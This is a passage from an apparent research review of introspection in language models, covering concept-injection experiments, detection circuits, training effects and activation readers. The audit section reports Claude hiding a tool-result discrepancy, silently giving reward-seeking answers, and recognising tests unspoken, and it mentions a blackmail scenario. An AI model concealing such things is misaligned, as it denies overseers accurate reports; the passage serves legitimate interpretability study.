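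The result was even clearer for line lengths. Claude can continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and Claude answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65.

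So Claude may report one part of its processing well and have no access to another, even when both concern the same fact. One count controls the line break, and the report is based on a different one. In an unaltered run the two normally agree, so the report is accurate. But they can differ, just as Meta-AQUA's trace would differ from its reasoning if a programmer changed the reasoning without updating the log. An accurate report of the line's length therefore does not show that the model can report how it determines where to break the line.

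Arithmetic shows the same split. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A model might well be able to report these intermediate results. The lens does not show how the network added 4 and 17 to get 21, which is the kind of step that Claude 3.5 Haiku described wrongly.

Reports of experience also depend on the J-space. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position in some of the middle layers, three Claude models still wrote fluently when asked for their stream of consciousness, but in a flat, mechanical style. Their writing changed in the same way when they described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The vivid language seems to come from a general ability to describe experiences, whoever is supposed to be having them, which counts against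 taking the models' reports of their own experience at face value.

### How far to trust the lens

The lens has a separate pattern for each token, so it can miss ideas without a one-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a list of words does not show how they are related. At some positions the researchers can't make sense of the words, and in the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise. A model may therefore be able to report a state that the lens doesn't show. Other tools, such as natural language autoencoders, describe activations in whole sentences, but with a greater risk of false details.

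*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) questions the averaging. It finds that the measured effects are concentrated in certain pairs of positions, argues that the other pairs act as noise, and proposes building the lens only from the strongest pairs. The swaps are also less reliable than the best examples suggest. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent together, but across 192 swaps of various concepts, the expected new answer ranked first in only 76. Failures were most common where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

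In one of the outside commentaries Anthropic invited on the study, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts the main result and reports that his team reproduced parts of it in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Swapping word patterns weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, and instructions to hold a concept in mind had moderate success. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be because his team made mistakes or because the model is less capable. On questions that required two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so those tests did not show that the model was reasoning through the intermediate fact.

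Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, also writing in the external commentary, find strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less convinced that these representations form a single system with shared mechanisms, because a method that selects patterns for their influence on words would also find patterns that had little else in common. If they are right, a model's ability to report one such pattern would be weak evidence that it could report another.

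Even a perfect lens would not settle whether the reportable patterns are second-order. When Claude copied out a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange", "thinking" and "focused". The last two could represent the fact that the model is thinking about oranges or, equally, the prompt's instruction to concentrate on something, and the lens would show the same words in either case.

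## Tracing how a report is produced inside a model

A correct "yes" to Lindsey's question could come from a network that represents its own thoughts or from a simple threshold on the size of its activations, like the one Singh and colleagues imagine. More trials of the same kind would not show which one produced it, so researchers have to find the components that produce the report and change them.

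Researchers mainly use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Both runs use the same text, but researchers plant a concept, such as bread, in one of them. They save one component's output from the altered run and substitute it for that component's output in the unaltered run. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", that output is enough to produce the report. They can also copy the component's ordinary output into the altered run. If the answer changes from "yes" back to "no", the report depended on the component's altered output. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a network may have several components that can do the same job.

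### Looking for a single "yes" direction

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials for each. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the replies claimed to notice an injected thought. Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections on average and had no false alarms. The trials were numbered from 1 to 10, and the number could bias the reply. Labeling a trial "Trial 30", for example, reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

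Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including "garlic", which it always detected. It never detected 63 others, including "silk" and "mirrors". Longer vectors were not easier to detect (the correlation was −0.15), which is evidence against a simple size threshold for detection, although most of the vectors were fairly similar in length.

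A general push towards "yes", like the one Hahami and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, could also produce this spread if some concept vectors happened to point along a direction that favours "yes" and others did not. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They took the direction from the average vector of the less-detected group to that of the more-detected group, and split every concept vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. Then they swapped one of the two parts with the corresponding part of a random concept's vector from the other group.

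| Vector injected | Often-detected concepts | Seldom-detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along the direction exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Each exchange closed between 38% and 47% of the gap between the two groups' rates. If this direction alone determined detection, the first exchange would have reversed the rates and the second would have changed nothing, so the direction matters but is not the only factor. It seems to be related to confidence. It promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and adding it to ordinary conversations made Gemma's replies more assertive. A push towards assertive answers may therefore explain part of the detections, but it leaves at least as much unexplained.

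In a second test, the researchers injected differences between pairs of concepts, such as "garlic minus trees" and then "trees minus garlic". These vectors are exact opposites, so if one pushes the model towards "yes" along a single direction, the other must push it away. Yet both vectors were detected in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of seldom-detected ones. Opposite vectors have the same length, so a threshold on length could also produce this result, but such a threshold is unlikely because length was not linked to detection.

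### How Gemma's default "no" gives way

Besides attention, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Macar and colleagues took the layers after layer 37 one at a time and replaced each MLP's output with its average from unaltered runs. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

The output of an MLP is hard to interpret directly, so the researchers used transcoders, substitutes that other researchers had trained to imitate each MLP. A transcoder expresses what the MLP computes as a combination of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. These transcoders had about 262,000 features per layer, with only a small share active at once.

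The features suggest this sequence. An injected concept first activates many features in the layers just after the injection, especially layer 38. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal phrases. The carriers suppress a second group, the gates, in layers 45 to 61. On ordinary text, the most influential gate responds just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". Without an injection, the gates are active and push the model to answer "no". An injection reduces their activity, so the model can answer "yes".

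The gates are most active with no injection and fall silent when the researchers add a vector *or* its opposite. A single feature cannot do this on its own, because it responds to a weighted sum of its inputs and can only rise or only fall as the strength goes from negative to positive. Two carriers feeding one gate can. In a toy version, let s be the strength of the injection:

gate = max(0, 10 − a − b), where a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, −s)

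With no injection, the gate's value is 10. At an injection strength of 6, the first carrier lowers it to 4, and at −6 the second carrier does the same. With enough carriers, each responding to a different direction, a gate can respond to many different disturbances.

Interventions on the model support this sequence. Resetting 200 gate features to their unaltered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their altered values into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection on up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most directly favour "yes" had no measurable effect, so the model says "yes" mainly because its tendency to say "no" weakens. The evidence is far more spread out, and reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting 441,000 carriers. Resetting the carriers that feed the main gate roughly doubled the gate's activity, even for "monuments",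 which Gemma never detected. In that case the carriers were apparently working, but too weakly to produce a detection.

Naming the concept depends largely on other components, in later layers. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model say what the thought was about. Naming improved as they moved the injection towards the last layers, while detection was best with injection in the middle layers. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

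Lederman and Mahowald propose that detection carries no content, and the gates do seem to pass on little about what was planted. But resetting the carriers reduced naming to 38.3%, so the evidence that leads Gemma to answer "yes" includes information about the concept. Detection in Gemma appears to start from this specific evidence and then discard most of the detail.

### Ten words, one of them altered

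The transcoders and the judging model could both introduce errors. Zou, Sun and colleagues used neither in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September 2026. Their prompt lists ten words with labels such as 0 to 9. They add a concept vector at one of the words on altered trials and add nothing on clean trials. The model must give the label of the altered word, or answer "none" if no word was altered. Its answer is whichever of the eleven permitted responses scores highest at the first output position, so it can't draw inferences from text it has already written, and nobody has to interpret a reply.

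The labels were digits, letters and number words, each in the usual order and shuffled. The table gives averages over these six versions. Guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. d′ compares how often the model named any word on altered trials and on clean ones.

| Model | Correct word on altered trials | "None" on clean trials | Worst version on clean trials | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
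| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% (shuffled number words) | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% (shuffled digits) | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% (shuffled number words) | 1.9 |

Llama did poorly on clean trials, correctly answering "none" on only 4 of 30 prompts with shuffled digits and 8 of 30 with shuffled number words. In those versions, its reports of a change were weak evidence that one had occurred, though it still located real changes better than chance.

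The concepts were also favourable, because Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary and kept the 300 words whose vectors that model located best. With digits in order, Gemma located the vectors for a sample of these words 83.7% of the time. For words from the bottom of a shortlist of 3,000, Gemma's accuracy was 18.3% and Qwen's was 1.7%.

Two controls narrow down what the models respond to. In the first, the researchers added random vectors of matching length at the same place, and none of the models became more likely to name a word. Qwen, for instance, named one on 3.4% of these trials and 3.3% of clean ones. If the models responded only to the size of a disturbance, they would have reacted to these vectors too. In the second, the researchers wrote the concept's word into the list instead of injecting its vector. The models picked it out at most 10.7% of the time, so an out-of-place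 word was not enough either.

### Separating whether from where

Zou and colleagues trained a search procedure to pick 32 attention heads in the middle layers, 3–4% of each model's total, whose outputs together most influenced whether the model named a word. They ran it once to find heads that could produce such a report in a clean run and once to find heads that could suppress it in an altered run. About half the heads appeared in both searches. Zou and colleagues call them gate heads, but they are attention heads, unlike the gates in Gemma 3 27B, which are MLP features.

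A search for heads that change the answer will tend to find some, so the controls are important. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects. The researchers chose the heads using digits in order as the labels, and the same heads also worked with new concepts, new word lists and the other five sets of labels.

The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time and found one or two in a slightly later layer of each model that affected *which* word it named: two in layer 24 of Qwen, one in layer 17 of Llama and two in layer 29 of Gemma. At the point where the answer forms, these "router heads" attend to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that other word on 63.2% of trials and the altered one on 1.6%. Llama behaved similarly. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named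 the other word on 36.0% of trials and the altered one on 27.6%.

A crossed intervention distinguishes the gate heads from the router heads. Starting from a clean run, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with one word altered (for example, word 2), and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with a different word altered (for example, word 7). If both groups carried the same information, the model should have named the two words about equally often.

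| Intervention and answer | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered run, no patch: "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Altered run, clean gate heads: "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Clean run, no patch: names a word | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Clean run, altered gate heads: names a word | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Crossed: names the router heads' word | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
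| Crossed: names the gate heads' word | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

The answers followed the router heads. But when the gate heads had their clean outputs in an altered run, supplying the router heads with a location did little to restore the report, and Qwen still answered "none" 76.3% of the time. A model can therefore report no change even when the location is available in the heads that normally supply it. The roles of the two groups are not fully separate, since giving only the router heads their clean outputs in an altered run also made "none" more common.

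The gate heads may also help explain why some concepts are easier to locate. An attention head compares a query at the current token with a key at each earlier token and takes the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Concepts the model located well changed the keys only slightly more than concepts it located poorly (the main component was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large), but the queries picked up that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a model reports a disturbance therefore depends partly on whether its heads are sensitive to the disturbance's direction.

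### One mechanism or two

In both accounts, the model answers "no" by default and must override that answer before it reports anything. Both also find that different components determine whether the model reports and what it reports, and that the direction of a disturbance matters more than its size. Lindsey had already suggested the importance of direction by proposing an anomaly detector that might be specialised for certain directions.

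Macar and colleagues found that switching off all the attention in any one layer barely affected detection, whereas Zou and colleagues changed their models' answers by altering just 32 attention heads. One reason for the difference may be that these heads were in several layers and were altered together. The tasks also differ. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues followed, the vector is present at the token where the answer forms, so attention does not have to move it there. In the list task, the vector is at an earlier word, and only attention can bring it forward. Zou and colleagues did not examine what MLPs do with it afterwards.

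The injections also came at very different depths, at layer 37 of 62 in one study and at layer 0 or 3 in the other. The two studies may have traced different detectors, one for a concept that does not fit the conversation and one for a damaged word. Tracing both tasks in the same model would help settle this.

Each method has limits. A transcoder only approximates an MLP, and the features it finds may not be the units the network uses to compute. But Macar and colleagues made their changes in the real model, so the approximation did not cause the drop in detection. The model that judges free replies could be systematically biased. Exact scoring avoids that problem, but with only eleven permitted answers it cannot show whether the tested model can identify what was planted.

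### What would distinguish a self-monitor

Neither circuit behaves like a threshold on size or a single push towards "yes", but that does not make either one second-order. Singh and colleagues point out that one state can vary reliably with another without being *about* it. Their example is a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature explains nothing more unless a larger system uses the bend as a stand-in for temperature.

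Zou and colleagues argue that their results favour what they call a functional metacognitive interpretation. Location information can reach the router heads and still go unreported, so the network is not simply translating a disturbance into a label. They regard anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it.

One weakness of this argument is that ordinary questions need the same kind of control. A model asked which of ten words is a fruit, with "none" as an option, must also determine whether to name one. All six versions of the task were about injections, so the gate heads might do this for any question of that form. The parts of Gemma's circuit can be interpreted similarly. A feature for geology becomes active in a conversation unrelated to geology, and a feature that precedes "no" becomes less active. Neither description involves the network's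 own state. But the parts of a self-monitor might look just as ordinary, so whether this circuit is one depends on how the rest of the network uses their combined signal.

There is little evidence for a signal with the broad range of causes and uses that Singh and colleagues wanted. The models in the list task ignored random vectors, which would be acceptable only if their signal meant something narrow, such as "a concept is active that the text does not explain". The closest evidence of a wider use is a side result from Macar and colleagues. They recalculated the average difference between often- and seldom-detected concepts at layer 45, after the network had processed the injections, and added it to unrelated conversations. The layer-37 version had affected only how assertive Gemma's replies were, but with this one the replies also expressed more surprise, though it is disputed what the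 surprise was about.

Activation patching could provide a stricter test. Suppose researchers had isolated a signal that seemed to indicate that a thought about bread was present. They could copy the signal, but not the bread pattern, into an unaltered run. If the signal represents the presence of the thought rather than bread itself, the model should report thinking about bread but be no more likely to mention bread in other tasks. They could then add the bread pattern while holding the signal at its ordinary level. The model should now mention bread more often but report that it isn't thinking about it.

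Experiments on Gemma have come close to the second result. With its gates reset, the model seldom reported a detection, but it could still name the concept nearly half the time when the researchers made it try. The experiments have not shown the first result. Copying the gates' altered values did produce false detections, but a gate carries little information about any particular concept, and the false detections would also occur if the copied values merely made the model less likely to say "no".

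An anomaly detector and a self-monitor should differ most clearly when nothing is out of place. In a conversation about sourdough, only a self-monitor should register the model's internal pattern for bread. But the model could also report that it was thinking about bread by relying on the text. To rule that out, the researchers would have to replace the signal that supposedly registers the bread pattern with one for the ocean, leaving the text and the bread pattern unchanged. If the model then reported that it was thinking about the ocean while it went on writing sensibly about bread, its report would be coming from a representation of its own state.

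## How training creates and suppresses self-reports

Post-training seems to give Gemma 3 27B the default "no" that must be overridden before it reports an injected thought. When Macar and colleagues gave the same test to Gemma's base model, it reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. The gate feature that matters most in the post-trained model also responded much more weakly to injections in the base model.

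### When the ability appears

Macar and colleagues tested the published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of post-training to find out which stage makes the difference. After the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, OLMo answered yes more often on sham trials than on trials with an injection. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. After DPO, OLMo had almost no false alarms and still detected some injections.

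The researchers then ran their own versions of this step using 5,000 pairs of answers. The table shows the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Training | Hits minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OLMo's own supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| OLMo's own DPO | +9.8 |
| More supervised fine-tuning, on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
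| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Detection seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers, since imitating the better answers did not help. The subject of the answers mattered little. Each type of data in the preference set produced some detection by itself, and leaving out any one type did not remove it. Macar and colleagues don't know why preference training has this effect. The effect was small. Even after standard DPO, the model detected and correctly named only 7.0% of the injected concepts. The grading counted garbled replies as "no", which may partly explain the negative scores, because an injection can garble a reply and sham trials have no injection.

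Fornasiere and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, but with dropout and noise instead of concepts, and found that the base model could already tell which of two sentences they had disturbed. It was almost always right when they compared only its scores for "A" and "B". The ability appeared late in pretraining, well after the model could answer simple questions about what such sentences said. The OLMo 3 base model that Rubin and colleagues tested could also locate altered sentences. But when Fornasiere and colleagues asked their base model whether they had disturbed a single sentence, it answered at chance.

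The form of the question can explain much of the conflict, since only the yes-or-no question requires a threshold for how much oddness warrants a "yes". But a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. If Gemma's base model had separated altered trials from sham trials with a d′ of 1, its false-alarm rate of 42.3% would have come with a hit rate of about 79%, but its actual hit rate was about 40%. Either the base model had no usable signal about these injections, or it had not learned to use the signal for this question.

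Later training seems to have linked OLMo's answers to the disturbance. After supervised fine-tuning, the model said yes more often as Fornasiere and colleagues increased the noise. DPO then made "yes" less common at every noise level. The two studies still disagree about the model after supervised fine-tuning, which responded to Fornasiere and colleagues' noise but not usefully to Macar and colleagues' concept vectors. The studies also disturbed different layers and scored the replies differently. Asking each published version of OLMo to locate the concept vectors would show whether the question or the type of disturbance explains the disagreement.

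### What a trained denial hides

Post-training also affects what models say about themselves. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Before any special training, the model usually replied that an AI language model cannot detect or interpret thoughts. It claimed to detect an injection in 3 of 240 trials that had one and in 4 of 60 sham trials. A stock reply like this doesn't show whether the network registered an injection.

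To test whether such replies masked a usable signal, Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

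The change may have made Gemma readier to say "yes" without making it better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. The altered model's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. The original model's d′ is uncertain because it had no false alarms, but it would also be about 1.8 if the true false-alarm rate were about 0.1%. Whether or not sensitivity improved, the original model had been answering "no" on many trials where it had information that could have supported a "yes".

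Such a model may have learned specifically to deny having internal states, or to say no whenever it is unsure. The evidence from OLMo favours the second explanation, since Fornasiere and colleagues traced its general reluctance to say yes to uncertain questions mainly to DPO. Macar and colleagues' other results fit the first explanation better, because correct detections rose substantially when they trained models to prefer answers that affirmed having thoughts and internal states. But that training could also have made the models more willing to say yes in general, so neither result settles the question for both models.

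Macar and colleagues found the clearest evidence of a hidden signal with a much smaller change. They left Gemma's weights alone and trained a single list of numbers, which they added to one layer's activations on every trial. They used 400 concepts for training and 100 others for testing. Adding the list at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, still without false alarms. Because the list is the same on every trial, it can't contain information about whether a concept was injected or which one it was, so that information must already have been available in the network.

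A model's denial that it has internal states to report is therefore weak evidence about what it could report. A model trained to claim that it has such states would be no more credible unless its statements varied with those states.

### Training models to notice injections

Fonseca Rivera trained the DeepSeek model to detect injections directly. He added a concept vector in layer 20 of 32, at the last token of the prompt only, so the model had to carry the information forward as it wrote its reply. On altered trials, the correct answer was "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. On an equal number of sham trials, the correct answer was that the model detected nothing. The training used 40 concepts, four injection strengths and five wordings of the question, one of which asked the model to run an "internal diagnostic".

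He then tested the model on 20 concepts it had not seen in training, including "volcano" and "origami". It detected 19 of the 20 at every injection strength. It also named 17 correctly at the lowest strength, but only 11 at the highest, because strong injections made it repeat itself or write garbled text. It had no false alarms in 60 sham trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

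Fonseca Rivera and David Africa later extended this work in *Steering Awareness*. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, their best results on new concepts were 95.5% detection and 71.2% identification, with no false alarms. They also found that successive layers turned different injected vectors towards a shared direction, which would let the models use one learned response for many concepts. However, the training made the models less likely to refuse requests they should refuse.

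Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained Llama models to locate injections instead. The models had to pick out which of ten sentences had received an injection, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They were tested on 50 new concepts, and their scores were averaged over many layers and injection strengths.

| Model and training | Correct sentence |
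|---|---|
| Llama 1B, before training | 9.6% |
| Llama 1B, trained on random vectors | 14.9% |
| Llama 1B, trained on concept vectors in one layer | 28.2% |
| Llama 1B, trained on concept vectors in varying layers | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B, before and after the same training | 14.4% and 34.7% |
| Llama 8B, before and after the same training | 16.8% and 28.3% |

Varying the layer more than doubled the smallest model's score, presumably because training in a single layer taught it to recognise only disturbances from that layer. The training had little effect on general ability, with the 1B model's score on a broad set of exam questions falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

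Hahami and colleagues also argue that the skill transferred to a task the models had not practised, judging which of two injections was stronger. When training also taught the 1B model to name the concept, its average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is no better than guessing (50%). Its accuracy reached 100% at the best combination of layer and strengths, compared with 49.9% before training, so the skill transferred under some conditions but not reliably.

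These studies show that a small network can learn to report planted states, including concepts it was not trained on. Fonseca Rivera acknowledges that his model might be matching patterns in its activations without representing its own state. Hahami and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such training helps a model report anything that arises in ordinary use, such as a conflict between two readings of an ambiguous prompt.

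### Describing what training has taught

Other researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and then ask it to describe that behaviour. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions, such as which flat or loan to choose, by giving each attribute a random weight. For example, natural light might count twice as much as quiet surroundings. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, though they had been trained only on choices. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including those about decisions for which the researchers had not given them any weights. Random weights are a useful control because a model can't work them out from what people usually want in a flat.

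Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks or writing insecure code. The training didn't name the tendency or teach the models to describe themselves, but they could often describe the tendency afterwards. One model trained on insecure code described the code it wrote as insecure.

A model's description of a learned tendency can be accurate without depending on the behaviour it describes. Training on risky choices might strengthen a general association with risk, which then affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. The description would then match the choices even though the model had not examined how it chooses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites follow-up work by Wang and colleagues in which models sometimes kept the ability to describe a learned tendency even when training had changed only one constant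 vector. This makes the explanation more plausible, because such a change could easily affect both choices and self-descriptions.

It is also hard to train a model to describe its behaviour when it has only one set of behaviours, because it can memorise the right description. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues avoid this by training many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, such as playing down medical problems or mentioning tidal pools in every context. They then train one adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. All the copies share the adapter, so the differences between their descriptions must come from the copies themselves. Anthropic reports that the adapters also worked on models whose behaviours and training were very different from those used to build them. Accuracy improved with larger models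 and more varied training data.

### Right answers from the wrong signal

All of these methods reward accurate reports, but a model can sometimes produce an accurate report from something that merely accompanies the state. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett describe a version of this problem in experiments. An intervention may change a model's state and also change its report by a separate route. The report is then accurate, but it depends on the intervention and not on the state.

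Suppose researchers train a model to report whether an internal signal of confidence is high or low. In the training questions, the signal is high for 90% of famous places and low for 90% of obscure ones, so a model that ignores the signal and answers only from the place's fame will be right 90% of the time. If the researchers set the signal to high or low at random in half of all training trials, without changing the questions, that model would be right half the time on those trials and 70% of the time overall. A model that reads the signal would always be right, so training would favour using the signal.

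Zilu Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary of the paper, accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on correlated information instead of the signal itself, and training on interventions reduces this reliance.

The intervention removes some correlations but can leave others intact. Fonseca Rivera's training kept the text the same and varied the injection, so his model could not rely on the text. But every injection also disturbed the network, and that disturbance could have prompted the model to say "I detect" while the concept vector separately pushed it to name the concept. Morris and Plunkett consider the yes-or-no question the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of receiving an injection.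 That argument works for a model without special training, but training on injections creates that connection.

### Reading activations from outside

An external reader is a separate model or module that puts another model's activations into words. It doesn't need that model to have a way to report its own states, so it may reveal a state that the model can't or doesn't report.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a reader from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations. If h is the list of activations and z the description, training reduces the average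 of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original list and the reconstruction. Nobody has to supply the correct description. A description earns a good score if it contains what the reconstructor needs.

The researchers measured success as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructor explained. If always guessing the average activations gave a squared error of 10, and the reconstructor's error was 3, the share would be 0.7. Their readers for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score alone doesn't guarantee honest descriptions, since the two copies could develop a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning.

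Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word appeared, as if the model had inferred that the user's native language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

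In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method of tracing influences through the network supported this account. An ordinary user would have had no reason to suspect that the number did not come from the tool.

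The audit also found signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. In one test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations read in part "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To look for this in more transcripts, the researchers examined 50 tokens from each and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Under this rule, even a 1% error rate, with errors independent of one another, would lead them to count about 40% of ordinary transcripts. They counted only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing tests.

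The descriptions often contain false details. One, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and claims about what Claude was thinking may have a different error rate. A reader of the activations might also recover the text from them and guess what a model would think about it, much as a model can guess its own state from a prompt.

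One experiment provides better evidence that the descriptions capture something Claude uses. Researchers asked Claude for an odd number but revealed in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty, and turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's activations at one token, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

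### Whether a model explains itself better

If a separate copy can describe a model's activations, the model may have no special advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Belinda Li and colleagues, tested for such an advantage. The researchers trained models to describe what activation patterns stood for, how changing activations would affect an answer, and which parts of a prompt mattered, using existing methods of analysis to produce the correct answers for training. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

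This is a form of privileged access, but it may come from a shared format. A model's layers already use the format of its own activation patterns, while another model has to learn that format from examples. A copy with the same weights should have the same advantage, although it would be describing a pattern from another run. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* uses this shared format by feeding a pattern back into the same model in place of a word and asking for an explanation. Without an adapter, the explanations were sometimes entirely made up. Adding one with a few thousand parameters made them reliable enough to be useful. The same network explains the pattern but receives it as an input, so the explanation is closer to an external reading than to a report on the current run.

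In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis, Li and colleagues trained models on explanations of a similar model's predictions. Surprisingly, the trained models often explained their own current behaviour more faithfully than that of the model they had learned from. One possible reason is that a model can predict a similar model most easily by using whatever produces its own behaviour. The effect appeared only while the training explanations remained similar enough to the learning model's own behaviour.

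## Results across model families, sizes and architectures

Most of the experiments so far used one model or a handful. A claim that a result holds more widely could mean that it also appears in transformers from other developers, that it is stronger in larger models, or that it also appears in networks of other designs. Each of these claims needs different evidence. For example, if Claude does better than Llama, that doesn't show that size helps, because the two also differ in training data and post-training. Percentages from different studies are even harder to compare, because the wording of the questions and the injection settings vary between studies. The most useful comparisons come from asking several models the same questions.

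### Claude models and their helpful-only variants

Lindsey compared nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected thoughts most often, and some of the others succeeded at lower rates. These two were also the newest and most capable models, so Lindsey suggested that introspection improves with general ability. But many things changed between Claude versions, and Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so the ranking cannot show whether size matters. In the aquarium experiment, however, all nine models responded to the instruction, regardless of their ability.

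The effect of post-training is easier to isolate, because Anthropic also has unreleased "helpful-only" variants of its models, which start from the same pretrained networks but are post-trained to avoid refusals. Some older production models tended not to go along with introspective exercises. Their helpful-only variants did better, and that difference must come from post-training. A low score for an older Claude model may therefore reflect its habit of declining such questions. Similarly, Gemma detected more injections after researchers weakened its tendency to refuse.

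### One experiment on three public models

The Prague researchers repeated their experiment on two larger models from different developers. In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of altered trials answered "yes" and the share of sham trials answered "no", so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the most information they recovered about the planted concept with any prompt, out of a possible 3.17 bits.

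| Model | Accuracy, direct question only | Accuracy, with the document on introspection | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |

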